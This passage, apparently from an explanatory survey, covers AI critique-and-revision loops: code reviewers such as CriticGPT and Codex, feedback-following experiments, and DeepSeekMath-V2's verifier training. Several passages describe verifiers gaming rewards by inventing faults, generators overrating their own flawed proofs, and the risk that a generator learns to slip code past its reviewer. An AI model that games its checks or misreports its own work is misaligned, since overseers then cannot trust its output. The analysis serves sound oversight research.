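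$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues could not say which value was best for improving ChatGPT, because they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each one. The teams of people and CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any λ, because they invented fewer bugs for the same level of thoroughness.

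When a model revises its work in response to criticism, false alarms can also lead it to replace right answers with wrong ones. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. They compared three critics, all running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit a set of 90 answers, 42 of them wrong.

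| Critic | Wrong answers rejected, of 42 | Right answers rejected, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from the agent's record and looks nothing up | 6 | 0 |
| Rechecks the whole task using the web | 20 | 3 |
| Picks out a few doubtful claims and looks them up | 30 | 10 |

One critic looked nothing up. It caught obvious failures, such as a crashed step, but accepted confident claims that had poor sources. A second critic rechecked everything, and it tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the agent's mistakes. The third, DeepVerifier, asks at most three narrow questions, such as whether a specific source supports a specific claim. It found the most errors but also raised the most false alarms.

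With DeepVerifier critiquing its answers, the agent's accuracy on the full GAIA test of research tasks rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round, then fell to about 59% by the tenth. After the early rounds the agent corrected few or no wrong answers, but DeepVerifier kept rejecting right ones, and the agent changed some of those to wrong answers.

### Giving the critic tools

DeepVerifier's advantage came partly from looking things up. An earlier system, CRITIC, made this the centre of the loop. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, used one model as generator, critic and reviser, and got the outside information from a tool:

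1. The model writes an answer.
2. It consults a tool suited to the task. For factual questions this is a Google search that returns up to 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics it is a Python interpreter that runs the model's program. For offensive language it is Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a text is.
3. The model writes a critique that includes what the tool returned.
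4. If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop stops. Otherwise the model rewrites the answer and returns to the second step, for up to three or four rounds.

Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tools, so the model had to supply its own evidence. ChatGPT's results are below. F1 measures how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer.

| Task | First answer | Loop without the tool | Loop with the tool |
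|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions), F1 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts), F1 | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia), F1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % solved | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| TabMWP (mathematics with tables), % solved | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Prompts with a toxic result in 25 tries, % (lower is better) | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

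Search accounted for most of the gain on factual questions. The timing of the search also mattered. ReAct, in which the model used the same search tool while composing its answer, scored 8.2 points lower on average than CRITIC, in which the model drafted an answer from memory and then checked it.

In mathematics, ChatGPT gained only one or two points more with the interpreter than without it. This is probably because an interpreter reveals crashes and shows the result, but gives no error message when a program runs smoothly and calculates the wrong quantity. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 1.8 points on GSM8K without the interpreter and gained 2.1 with it.

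The fall in toxicity is harder to interpret because Perspective supplied both the criticism and the final score. The loop produced texts that Perspective rated as less toxic, but people might have judged them differently.

A critic that can run checks still has to choose the right ones. If it reads the agent's own account first, it may adopt the agent's definition of success. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides verification among six model roles to guard against this. One role writes the acceptance criteria from the task description and basic facts about the starting files, without seeing any of the agent's work, so the agent can't reduce the goal to "the provided tests pass". Other roles propose checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then computes the verdict, and a check that crashes never counts as a pass.

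Sun and colleagues added this critic to an agent as it worked. On 87 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, the number solved rose from 63 to 73, with 16 tasks gained and 6 lost. On 50 tasks that involved reproducing software vulnerabilities, it rose from 37 to 45. The agent attempted each task only once with the critic and once without it. The work took about ten times as long with the critic. On Terminal-Bench, the loop also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without the critic's approval. Some of the gain may come from being sent back to work, and the unaided agent did not have the same amount of computation.

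### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT worked on short, self-contained programs, but most professional programming consists of changing large ones. A developer submits each change as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed, and somebody reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained for this job as part of its Codex coding models. In October 2025, it reviewed more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, as well as every pull request within OpenAI.

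Earlier automatic reviewers were usually given only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This made reviews fast, but left out how a change affected the rest of the project. For example, if a developer changes a function to return a distance in metres instead of feet, the function itself may be correct while an unedited file still treats the result as feet. A reviewer that can search the whole repository, which holds all the project's code, can find that file. It can also find that a check that seems to be missing exists elsewhere, and so avoid reporting a false problem. If it can run the code, it can test a suspected problem before reporting it.

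When OpenAI gave GPT-5 repository access and code execution, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The better information improved both recall and precision, whereas changing the length of a critique only trades one for the other. Training the model for review helped further. Trębacz and colleagues report only the combined effect of repository access and code execution, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

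### When a comment is worth making

Developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time, so OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision. Its rule is that a comment should have the highest possible expected value, which it calculates as

$$V = P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

C<sub>saved</sub> is the cost that a correct comment avoids, and C<sub>check</sub> is the cost of having a person check the comment, which somebody pays whether or not it is right. C<sub>false alarm</sub> is the additional damage from a wrong one. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, V is positive when

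$$p > \frac{C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that checking any comment takes 10 minutes and that a false alarm costs another 20.

| Reported problem | Minutes saved if correct | Value at p = 50%, minutes | p needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug that would take the product offline | 240 | +100 | 12% |
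| Ordinary bug | 60 | +10 | 38% |
| Confusing error message | 15 | −12.5 | 86% |
| Typo in a note to other programmers | 5 | −17.5 | Impossible |

The reviewer should warn of a possible disaster even if the warning is probably mistaken, but it should never mention a typo, because checking the comment takes more time than fixing the typo is worth. How confident the reviewer should be before commenting therefore depends on how serious the problem would be, so OpenAI lets each project give the reviewer its own instructions about what to report.

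In practice, it is hard to estimate how long checking a comment will take and how much harm a false alarm will do. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing comments on familiar code and discovering only after investigating for an hour that Codex was right. If checking took an hour, the ordinary bug in the table would be worth reporting only if the reviewer were certain. A false alarm also does more harm if it leads people to stop reading the reviewer's comments, because they then miss the correct ones too.

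False alarms matter much less when a critic is used only to train a generator, because no developer has to read its complaints. Missed errors, however, train the generator to treat faulty code as acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tune their training critics to catch as many errors as possible. These critics can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer the developer's intent. The same reasoning applies to the verifiers that some laboratories train to grade mathematical proofs.

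False alarms during training can do harm, however. If a critic consistently flags something harmless, the generator learns to avoid it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it could become overly cautious or stilted. They treat critiquing for training and writing reviews for people as separate tasks, and warn that a single verifier used for both may fail at both.

### What happens to the comments

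The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code that people wrote. More than 80% of the reactions that users leave on its comments are positive.

If a developer edits the code after a review comment, that is better evidence that the comment was right than a thumbs-up, but it isn't proof. A developer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, or put off fixing a minor bug that the reviewer correctly identified. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and repairing the problem, which reports often treat as the same.

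*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, an independent study by Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), collected 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in 341 public Python projects. Project members had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The reviewers comment on different things, so these rates are not a straightforward ranking of quality. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned code that did not work properly, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which dealt more with documentation and alternative approaches. Suggestions of that kind are often easier to accept, so a reviewer that followed OpenAI's rule and left out small matters might have a smaller share of its comments resolved.

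Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, developers had accepted the suggestion anyway. In 67 they said the comment was wrong, and in 112 they explained that the code was intentional, often for reasons specific to the project. Access to the repository helps with those intentional cases only if somebody has written the reasons down. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code, compared with 64.6% of the others.

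Anthropic took a slower approach with the reviewer it launched in March 2026. According to its documentation, *Code Review*, several agents search for different kinds of problem at the same time, and a separate step then tests their findings against the code's actual behaviour to remove false alarms. A review takes 20 minutes on average, and TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* gives a typical price of $15–25. The agents first look for as many problems as possible and the testing step then restores precision, but this takes more computation.

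Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that only 16% of the company's own pull requests used to receive substantive comments. daily.dev's *Code Review for Claude Code*, a summary of the launch, reports that 54% now do and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, since an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it.

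### When the critic and the generator are the same model

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to generate code and to review it. One good reason to share a model is that the reviewer improves whenever the generator does. Another is that the critic can recognise any mistake the writer can, which is why Saunders and colleagues trained one model to do both. But if the model is wrong about how a library works, it may write a bug and then approve it for the same reason. Models used as judges can also favour their own output, and a generator could learn to write code that gets past its reviewer, a risk Trębacz named in the talk.

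OpenAI's evidence is mixed. Trębacz and colleagues regard 46% and 53% as similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on Codex's code. But these percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they can't reveal a blind spot, which would lead it to make no comment.

A second test measured how many known bugs the new reviewer found with different amounts of computation. An earlier reviewer had found these bugs, and people had confirmed them. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, which supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it. However, it consistently found more of the known bugs in human code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as computation was reduced. This could be because the reviewer and Codex share blind spots, or because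 the bugs that remain in Codex's code are harder to find.

The test also can't reveal the worst blind spots, the mistakes that all the versions miss, because an earlier AI reviewer had already found every bug in it. Past failures are a better source of test bugs. OpenAI describes how engineers at the software company Datadog, which uses Codex, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to real incidents and ran the reviewer on each one. Those bugs had got through whatever review existed at the time. A collection meant to test for shared blind spots would need to include incidents caused by code from the same model.

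Another remedy is a critic with different weaknesses, such as a model from another company, a tool or a person. Two models can also debate an answer in front of a judge. People are the most independent of these critics, but they are commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen from its early 2024 level, to 36% of that level on changes made with AI and 46% on changes made without it. As before, about 80% of the changes made without AI received a formal review from another person. Reviewers may have less to say because automatic checks now catch the obvious problems, or they may be reading less carefully. Trębacz had already seen developers at OpenAI begin to treat the reviewer's approval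 as a sign that code was safe to release.

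## Testing whether the reviser can use correct criticism

A better critic helps a loop only if the reviser can act on the criticism. Let r be the share of wrong answers for which the critic gives a correct and complete criticism, and u the share of those that the reviser then fixes. Leaving lucky fixes aside, the share of wrong answers that a round fixes is

$$f = r \times u$$

A loop that fixes 40% of its errors may have a critic that catches 80% of them and a reviser that fixes half of those, in which case it needs a better reviser. Or the critic may catch only half of the errors and the reviser fix 80% of those, in which case the loop needs a better critic. A builder can find out which by giving the reviser criticism that is always correct and complete. This sets r to 1, so any remaining failures come from the reviser.

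### Nineteen models with exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, did this with writing tasks that a program can check completely. They used three kinds of constraint, with 480 cases of each:

- **Exact length:** the text must have an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and include a few given words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** given words must appear, in some cases at a set position or at the end of a sentence.
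- **Compositional:** the text must have a set number of sentences, and either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within length limits.

After each failed draft, the program listed every remaining violation and the model tried again, up to eight times. The same program decided whether the final text passed. These are the results for eight of the 19 models, as percentages of cases solved:

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Average |
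|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 99.8 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

No model outside the top three averaged more than 76%. Among these models, size was a poor predictor of performance. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, solved far more exact-length cases than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. The researchers turned off reasoning mode where they could in the models they ran themselves, which may have lowered the Qwen3 models' scores.

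The exact-length cases show most clearly how much revision can add. Only 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts passed, but it had solved 63.0% of the cases after two revisions and 96.0% after four. If it had instead written nine independent drafts for each case, and the program had kept any that passed, it would have solved at most about 38% at the same first-draft success rate. The two approaches use only roughly equal compute, because each revision also has to read the earlier drafts, but the difference in results is large. Revision could improve results much less on the compositional cases, where 96.5% of the same model's first drafts passed.

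### Starting from the same draft

A model might finish behind another simply because its first draft was worse. Jiang and colleagues therefore took 240 of the exact-length cases and had different models revise identical drafts:

| Author of the first draft | Solved with Llama 3.1 8B revising, % | Solved with another model revising, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6 | 15.8 (Qwen3 14B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 25.4 (Gemma 2 9B) |
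| GLM-4 9B | 85.4 | 8.3 (GLM-4 9B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 17.1 (Qwen3 14B), 33.8 (Gemma 2 9B), 12.9 (GLM-4 9B) |

Llama beat GLM by 77 points on drafts that GLM had written, so the gap comes from revising rather than drafting. However, the test covers only four fairly small models, each using its own conversation format, and format can matter a great deal. When the researchers replaced Llama's usual format with plain text in a separate test, its success on the exact-length cases fell from 79.0% to 47.7%. That is still well above the 30% that Gemma, the best of the other three, reached in its own format. But a builder who finds that a reviser fails to use correct feedback should check the format before replacing the model.

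### One correction in numbers

Suppose the target is 60 words and the draft has 72. The feedback gives both numbers and asks the model to delete 12 words. Let W(y<sub>t</sub>) be the number of words after t revisions, N the target, d<sub>t</sub> the error and a<sub>t</sub> the change in length that the reviser makes:

$$d_t = W(y_t) - N, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t$$

The error is +12, and only a change of −12 removes it.

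| What the reviser does | New length | New error |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes 12 words | 60 | 0 |
| Deletes 5 words | 67 | +7 |
| Rewords the text at the same length | 72 | +12 |
| Deletes 30 words | 42 | −18 |

The last edit overshoots the target length and leaves the text further from it than before. Even a cut of exactly the right length can fail if it removes a required word, because putting the word back changes the length again.

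A reviser whose edits are always too small can also stop short of the target. For example, it might delete only half the requested number of words, rounded down. If a draft starts 12 words too long, the excess falls to 6, then to 3, 2 and 1. Half of one rounds down to zero, so the reviser then deletes nothing and the draft stays one word too long.

To measure such habits, Jiang and colleagues gave ten models the same texts and asked them to add or delete between 1 and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the length unchanged in half of its attempts. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Some models responded mainly in one direction. The version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training made almost no change when asked to delete various numbers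 of words. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when asked to shorten a text, and added too little when asked to lengthen one. Each model showed much the same pattern on a second set of texts.

Gemma 2 9B solved only 30% of the exact-length cases, even though its median edits were fairly close to the requested size, whether it was adding or cutting words. It typically missed by a few words, which is a small error in ordinary editing but still counts as a failure when the length must be exact.

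### Returning to an earlier draft

Most failed runs repeated an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 85% of the exact-length failures, 79% of the lexical ones and 90% of the compositional ones. About half or more of the failures of each kind ended with the same draft three times in a row. Others ended in a cycle, such as alternating between two drafts.

Among exact-length cases still unsolved after four revisions, runs that had only repeated themselves had about a twentieth the odds of later success of runs that had never repeated themselves. This comparison adjusts for the size of the current error and other measured differences. Repetition need not be the cause, since a hard case could produce both the repeats and the failure. Extra rounds seldom helped. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

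One possible reason for the repeats is that the failed draft stays in the conversation, where the model can copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools and found that all six became more likely to write the same call again when the record included a failed call and its error message. They repeated the call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the text, whatever the error message said.

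This suggests that clearing the conversation could help. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and its feedback. Both continuations started from the same draft and feedback and had the same number of revisions left.

| Exact-length runs | Increase in new drafts at the next step, points | Solved with full conversation | Solved after clearing |
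|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 9 of 83 | 18 of 83 |
| GLM-4 9B | 49 | 4 of 120 | 10 of 120 |

Clearing the conversation made the models try something new, and more of their edits went in the right direction. But most runs still failed, and even Llama's doubling from 9 to 18 could be partly due to chance.

On the other kinds of constraint, clearing the earlier conversation sometimes made repetition more common. This was partly because, when a model's first revision copies its first draft, clearing recreates the input that led to the copy. Of 209 such runs, 199 produced the same text again. When these runs are excluded, clearing increased the share of new drafts in seven of nine combinations of model and task. So a loop that detects a repeat at the first revision needs to change something else, such as the instruction or the randomness of sampling.

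### Wrong answers that survive a good critique

Counting words is a narrow skill, so failures on these tasks might be weak evidence about reasoning. In *Feedback Friction*, a different team (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, science and factual questions. When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution. A filter removed the final answer from the critique, and the first model tried again, for up to ten rounds.

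The models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short. Extended reasoning did not remove the problem, which affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without it.

Multiple-choice questions provide a simple check. A model that never repeats a rejected answer must get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject. When Llama 4 Maverick was told only that its answers were wrong, it reached about 86% on the four-option science test GPQA. With detailed critiques, it reached 96.5%. Models often kept choosing the same one or two options, even though they were shown their rejected answers.

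The critiques were less reliable than a word counter. Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that remained in Claude's runs and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, to resistance to sound feedback and up to 31% to poor feedback. The two causes are not always easy to tell apart. In one example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout twice answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The critique suggested that another cereal came first but didn't mention wheat or give any evidence, so a human student might have kept the same answer.

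The researchers looked for a cause but found no consistent link with the model's confidence, the length of the reasoning required or how well known the subject was. Different models also tended to get stuck on different questions. More random sampling alone helped little. It helped more when the model generated 25 answers and the loop discarded any it had already rejected, but accuracy still fell short.

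*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook et al., 2026) reports similar limits in GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong solution to an equation three times. After the first hint it considered and rejected the objection, and after the second it repeated the answer without any visible reasoning.

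Klissarov and colleagues then trained the model on mathematics conversations in which a teacher with the solution gave hints, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer within the allowed number of turns. Its average score on three other kinds of problem, again with a teacher's hints, rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts left the average at 31.9%. Using feedback therefore seems to be partly a separate skill that training can improve, although most of this gain came from a language-puzzle test. They also ask whether such training could make a model too ready to agree, which would be a problem in a loop whose critic raises false alarms.

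How a loop passes criticism on can matter as much as the criticism itself, so a builder who measures only the reviewer can choose the wrong arrangement of agents. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two arrangements solving mathematics problems. In one set of runs, 88% of the reviewer's complaints were correct in the first arrangement and 72% in the second, but useful criticism changed the next answer only 9% of the time in the first, compared with 74% in the second.

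### Work without a complete list of faults

When given correct criticism, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 can satisfy nearly all simple constraints that a program can check. No program can check an essay or research report in the same way. A critic can name some of its faults, but nobody can be sure the list is complete, and a revision may introduce faults that the next critique misses.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured this damage in five agents that search the web and write long reports. Simulated users asked for one missing piece of content at a time. The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes, so they usually understood the criticism. But on average they also weakened or removed 31% of the required content that the reports had already covered. At that rate, if a report covers 12 of 20 required points, a revision that adds one will damage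 three or four others. Four of the five agents had lower overall coverage after the first revision.

Revisions also undid earlier corrections. By the fourth version of its reports, Perplexity's agent satisfied only 66% of all the requests it had received, although those requests remained in its input. In the exact-feedback experiment, the program would have reported each lost correction in the next round, but the simulated users raised only one fault per round, so most of the damage went unreported.

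When the users named several missing points at once, coverage rose more and the agents damaged less of the existing text. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that large models could satisfy nearly every item on a checklist once they knew which ones they had failed. To give this kind of feedback on a real essay, somebody first has to write the checklist.

For open-ended writing, a stronger reviser may also help more than a stronger critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compared smaller and larger models in both roles. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated higher, but the revised texts improved only slightly more on average. Larger revisers followed the critiques more closely and produced better texts. The same critique also helped some revisers more than others, so a critique's score alone poorly predicts how much the loop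 will improve the text.

Chen, Li and colleagues had a separate model that was good at following instructions make the revisions. With OpenAI's agent, this cut the share of damaged content from 30% to 11% and turned a loss of coverage into a gain. However, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 22 when the agent revised its own report. The agents in these tests ran on models from 2025 or earlier, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, and newer ones may do less damage. To find out, a builder has to recheck the whole document after each revision, including the parts that weren't criticized.

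## Training a verifier and a generator together on mathematical proofs

A simple program can check a word count, but not a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose. Proofs are still easier to judge than essays because mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, so a verifier can be trained on their judgments.

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards a model when its final number matches an answer key, without checking the reasoning. But a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final number to match. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek report that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. A critique loop gains little from such models because they are no better at judging proofs than at writing them. The researchers therefore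 tried to train models that judge proofs better than they write them.

### A verifier that could invent faults

The project started with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

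The verifier read a problem and a proof, listed any faults and gave its own score, s′. Its reward depended on how close this came to the experts' score, s:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier earns a reward of 1 when its score exactly matches the experts' score, and 0 when it gives full marks to a worthless proof. But the reward doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose the experts give a proof a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that misses this error but objects to a valid step can also give the proof 0 and earn the full reward. A generator that followed its criticism would then try to fix the valid step instead of the division.

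Shao and colleagues dealt with this by training a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check the first one's criticism. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to match those ratings. Its rating then became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

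The format term is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis that reports only invented faults gets zero reward, even if its score is exactly right.

Checking a list of reported faults is easier than finding the faults. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even when the proof is obviously faulty. The meta-verifier therefore guards only against false alarms, while the score reward penalises missed errors. A verifier that approved everything would satisfy the meta-verifier but receive no reward on the proofs that experts had scored 0.

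On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier rated the analyses, and the verifier had just been trained to earn high ratings from it. Some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to exploit the meta-verifier's weaknesses, so new expert ratings would be better evidence.

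### Paying the generator to admit its mistakes

The verifier's score could now serve as the generator's reward. But when the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the task and rewarded both parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

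R<sub>Y</sub> is the score s that the verifier gives the proof. R<sub>Z</sub> is the reward for the generator's self-assessment, which depends on how close the generator's own score s′ is to s and on whether the faults it lists are real.

Suppose the generator has written a proof with a fatal gap. If it gives itself full marks, it earns nothing. If it describes the gap and gives itself 0, it earns 0.24. If it repairs the gap first and then correctly gives itself full marks, it earns 1. The table works out these and other cases from the formula:

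| Proof | Self-assessment | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal gap (0) | No faults (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatal gap (0) | Describes the gap (0) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Minor omission (0.5) | No faults (1) | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Minor omission (0.5) | Describes the omission (0.5) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Correct (1) | Invents a fault (0.5) | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
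| Correct (1) | No faults (1) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The generator gets more reward for describing a known fault than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. It therefore does best by looking for faults while it can still repair them. The prompt also contains a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

The formula is less helpful when a proof is probably wrong but the generator can't reliably identify the fault. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of being correct and is otherwise fatally flawed, and the generator has a 50% chance of naming the real fault if there is one. Declaring the proof correct yields an expected 40% of the self-assessment reward. Declaring it wrong yields 30%, because the proof must be wrong (60%) and the generator must name the real fault (50%). The reward therefore favors declaring the proof correct even though it is probably wrong, so a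 high self-score may mean only that the model found no specific fault to report.

### Replacing the human labels

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler, and experts needed more time to find them. The verifier needed to learn from exactly these proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checking:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier reviews it m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the reviews confirm it.
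3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two training iterations, this procedure supplied all the labels. The researchers say quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgment, but they give no agreement rate.

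Repeating the check helps when the verifier detects a fault only some of the time. If each check has an independent 20% chance of detecting it, 16 checks have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the model can't identify why a step fails, the chance per check may be close to zero, and more checks will barely help. The procedure would then label the faulty proof correct and train the next verifier to accept the same mistake.

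The training schedule makes such shared blind spots more likely. In each iteration, the generator starts from the newly trained verifier's weights, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. By the end, one model does both jobs, so the verifier is not independent of the generator.

### Searching with thousands of proofs

The simplest way to use the finished model is to return its proof and self-assessment to it and ask for a better version. This continues until the model gives itself full marks or reaches a limit. Shao and colleagues tried it on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, with 32 separate runs per problem. The curves in *DeepSeekMath-V2* show these average scores:

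| Proof scored | One attempt per run | Up to eight attempts per run |
|---|---|---|
| Final proof of an average run | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Best of 32 runs, chosen by the model's own scores | 0.26 | 0.42 |

A single run of up to eight attempts scored about as well as the best of 32 separate attempts, so revision seems to have gained more than extra sampling would have. This is much better evidence for self-revision than the early loops provided, although DeepSeek's own verifier gave the scores, and the generator had trained to earn high scores from such a verifier.

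For the hardest problems, the researchers combined revision with a large search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. The search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each selected proof with 8 of its analyses, chosen at random but with preference for those that report faults. The model writes one new proof from each pair.
4. The new proofs join the pool, and the search returns to the second step. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 iterations.

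Each iteration can produce 64 × 8 = 512 new proofs. The paper does not state a total, but its settings imply an upper bound for each problem:

$$\text{proofs} = 64 + 16 \times 512 = 8{,}256$$

$$\text{checks} = 8{,}256 \times 64 = 528{,}384$$

This calculation assumes that every new proof gets 64 checks and that the search runs for all 16 iterations. The search could end after the first batch on an easier problem, but even then the model makes 64 times as many calls to check proofs as to write them.

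Requiring 64 approvals also means that even a low false-alarm rate can block many correct proofs. If each independent check wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, the proof has only about a 4% chance of passing all 64. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its chance is 53%. The search therefore depends on the meta-verifier to keep the verifier from reporting faults that don't exist. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a less demanding version of the same rule, accepting a proof if all eight checks approve it. Its verifier, also trained with a meta-verifier, scored 82.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, well above GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting.

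Mathematicians graded the best proofs that DeepSeek's search found:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit for another |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, with minor errors in the other; 118 of 120 points |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own proof, so a user would know not to rely on the proof.

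All these contests took place before DeepSeek published the model in November 2025, so its training data may have included some solutions. The results also combine the effects of training and search. A loop can help a lot even without special training. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes an earlier system that prompted existing models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to check and refine their proofs. That system also solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, far more than the same models could solve without the loop.

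### Aletheia separates the roles

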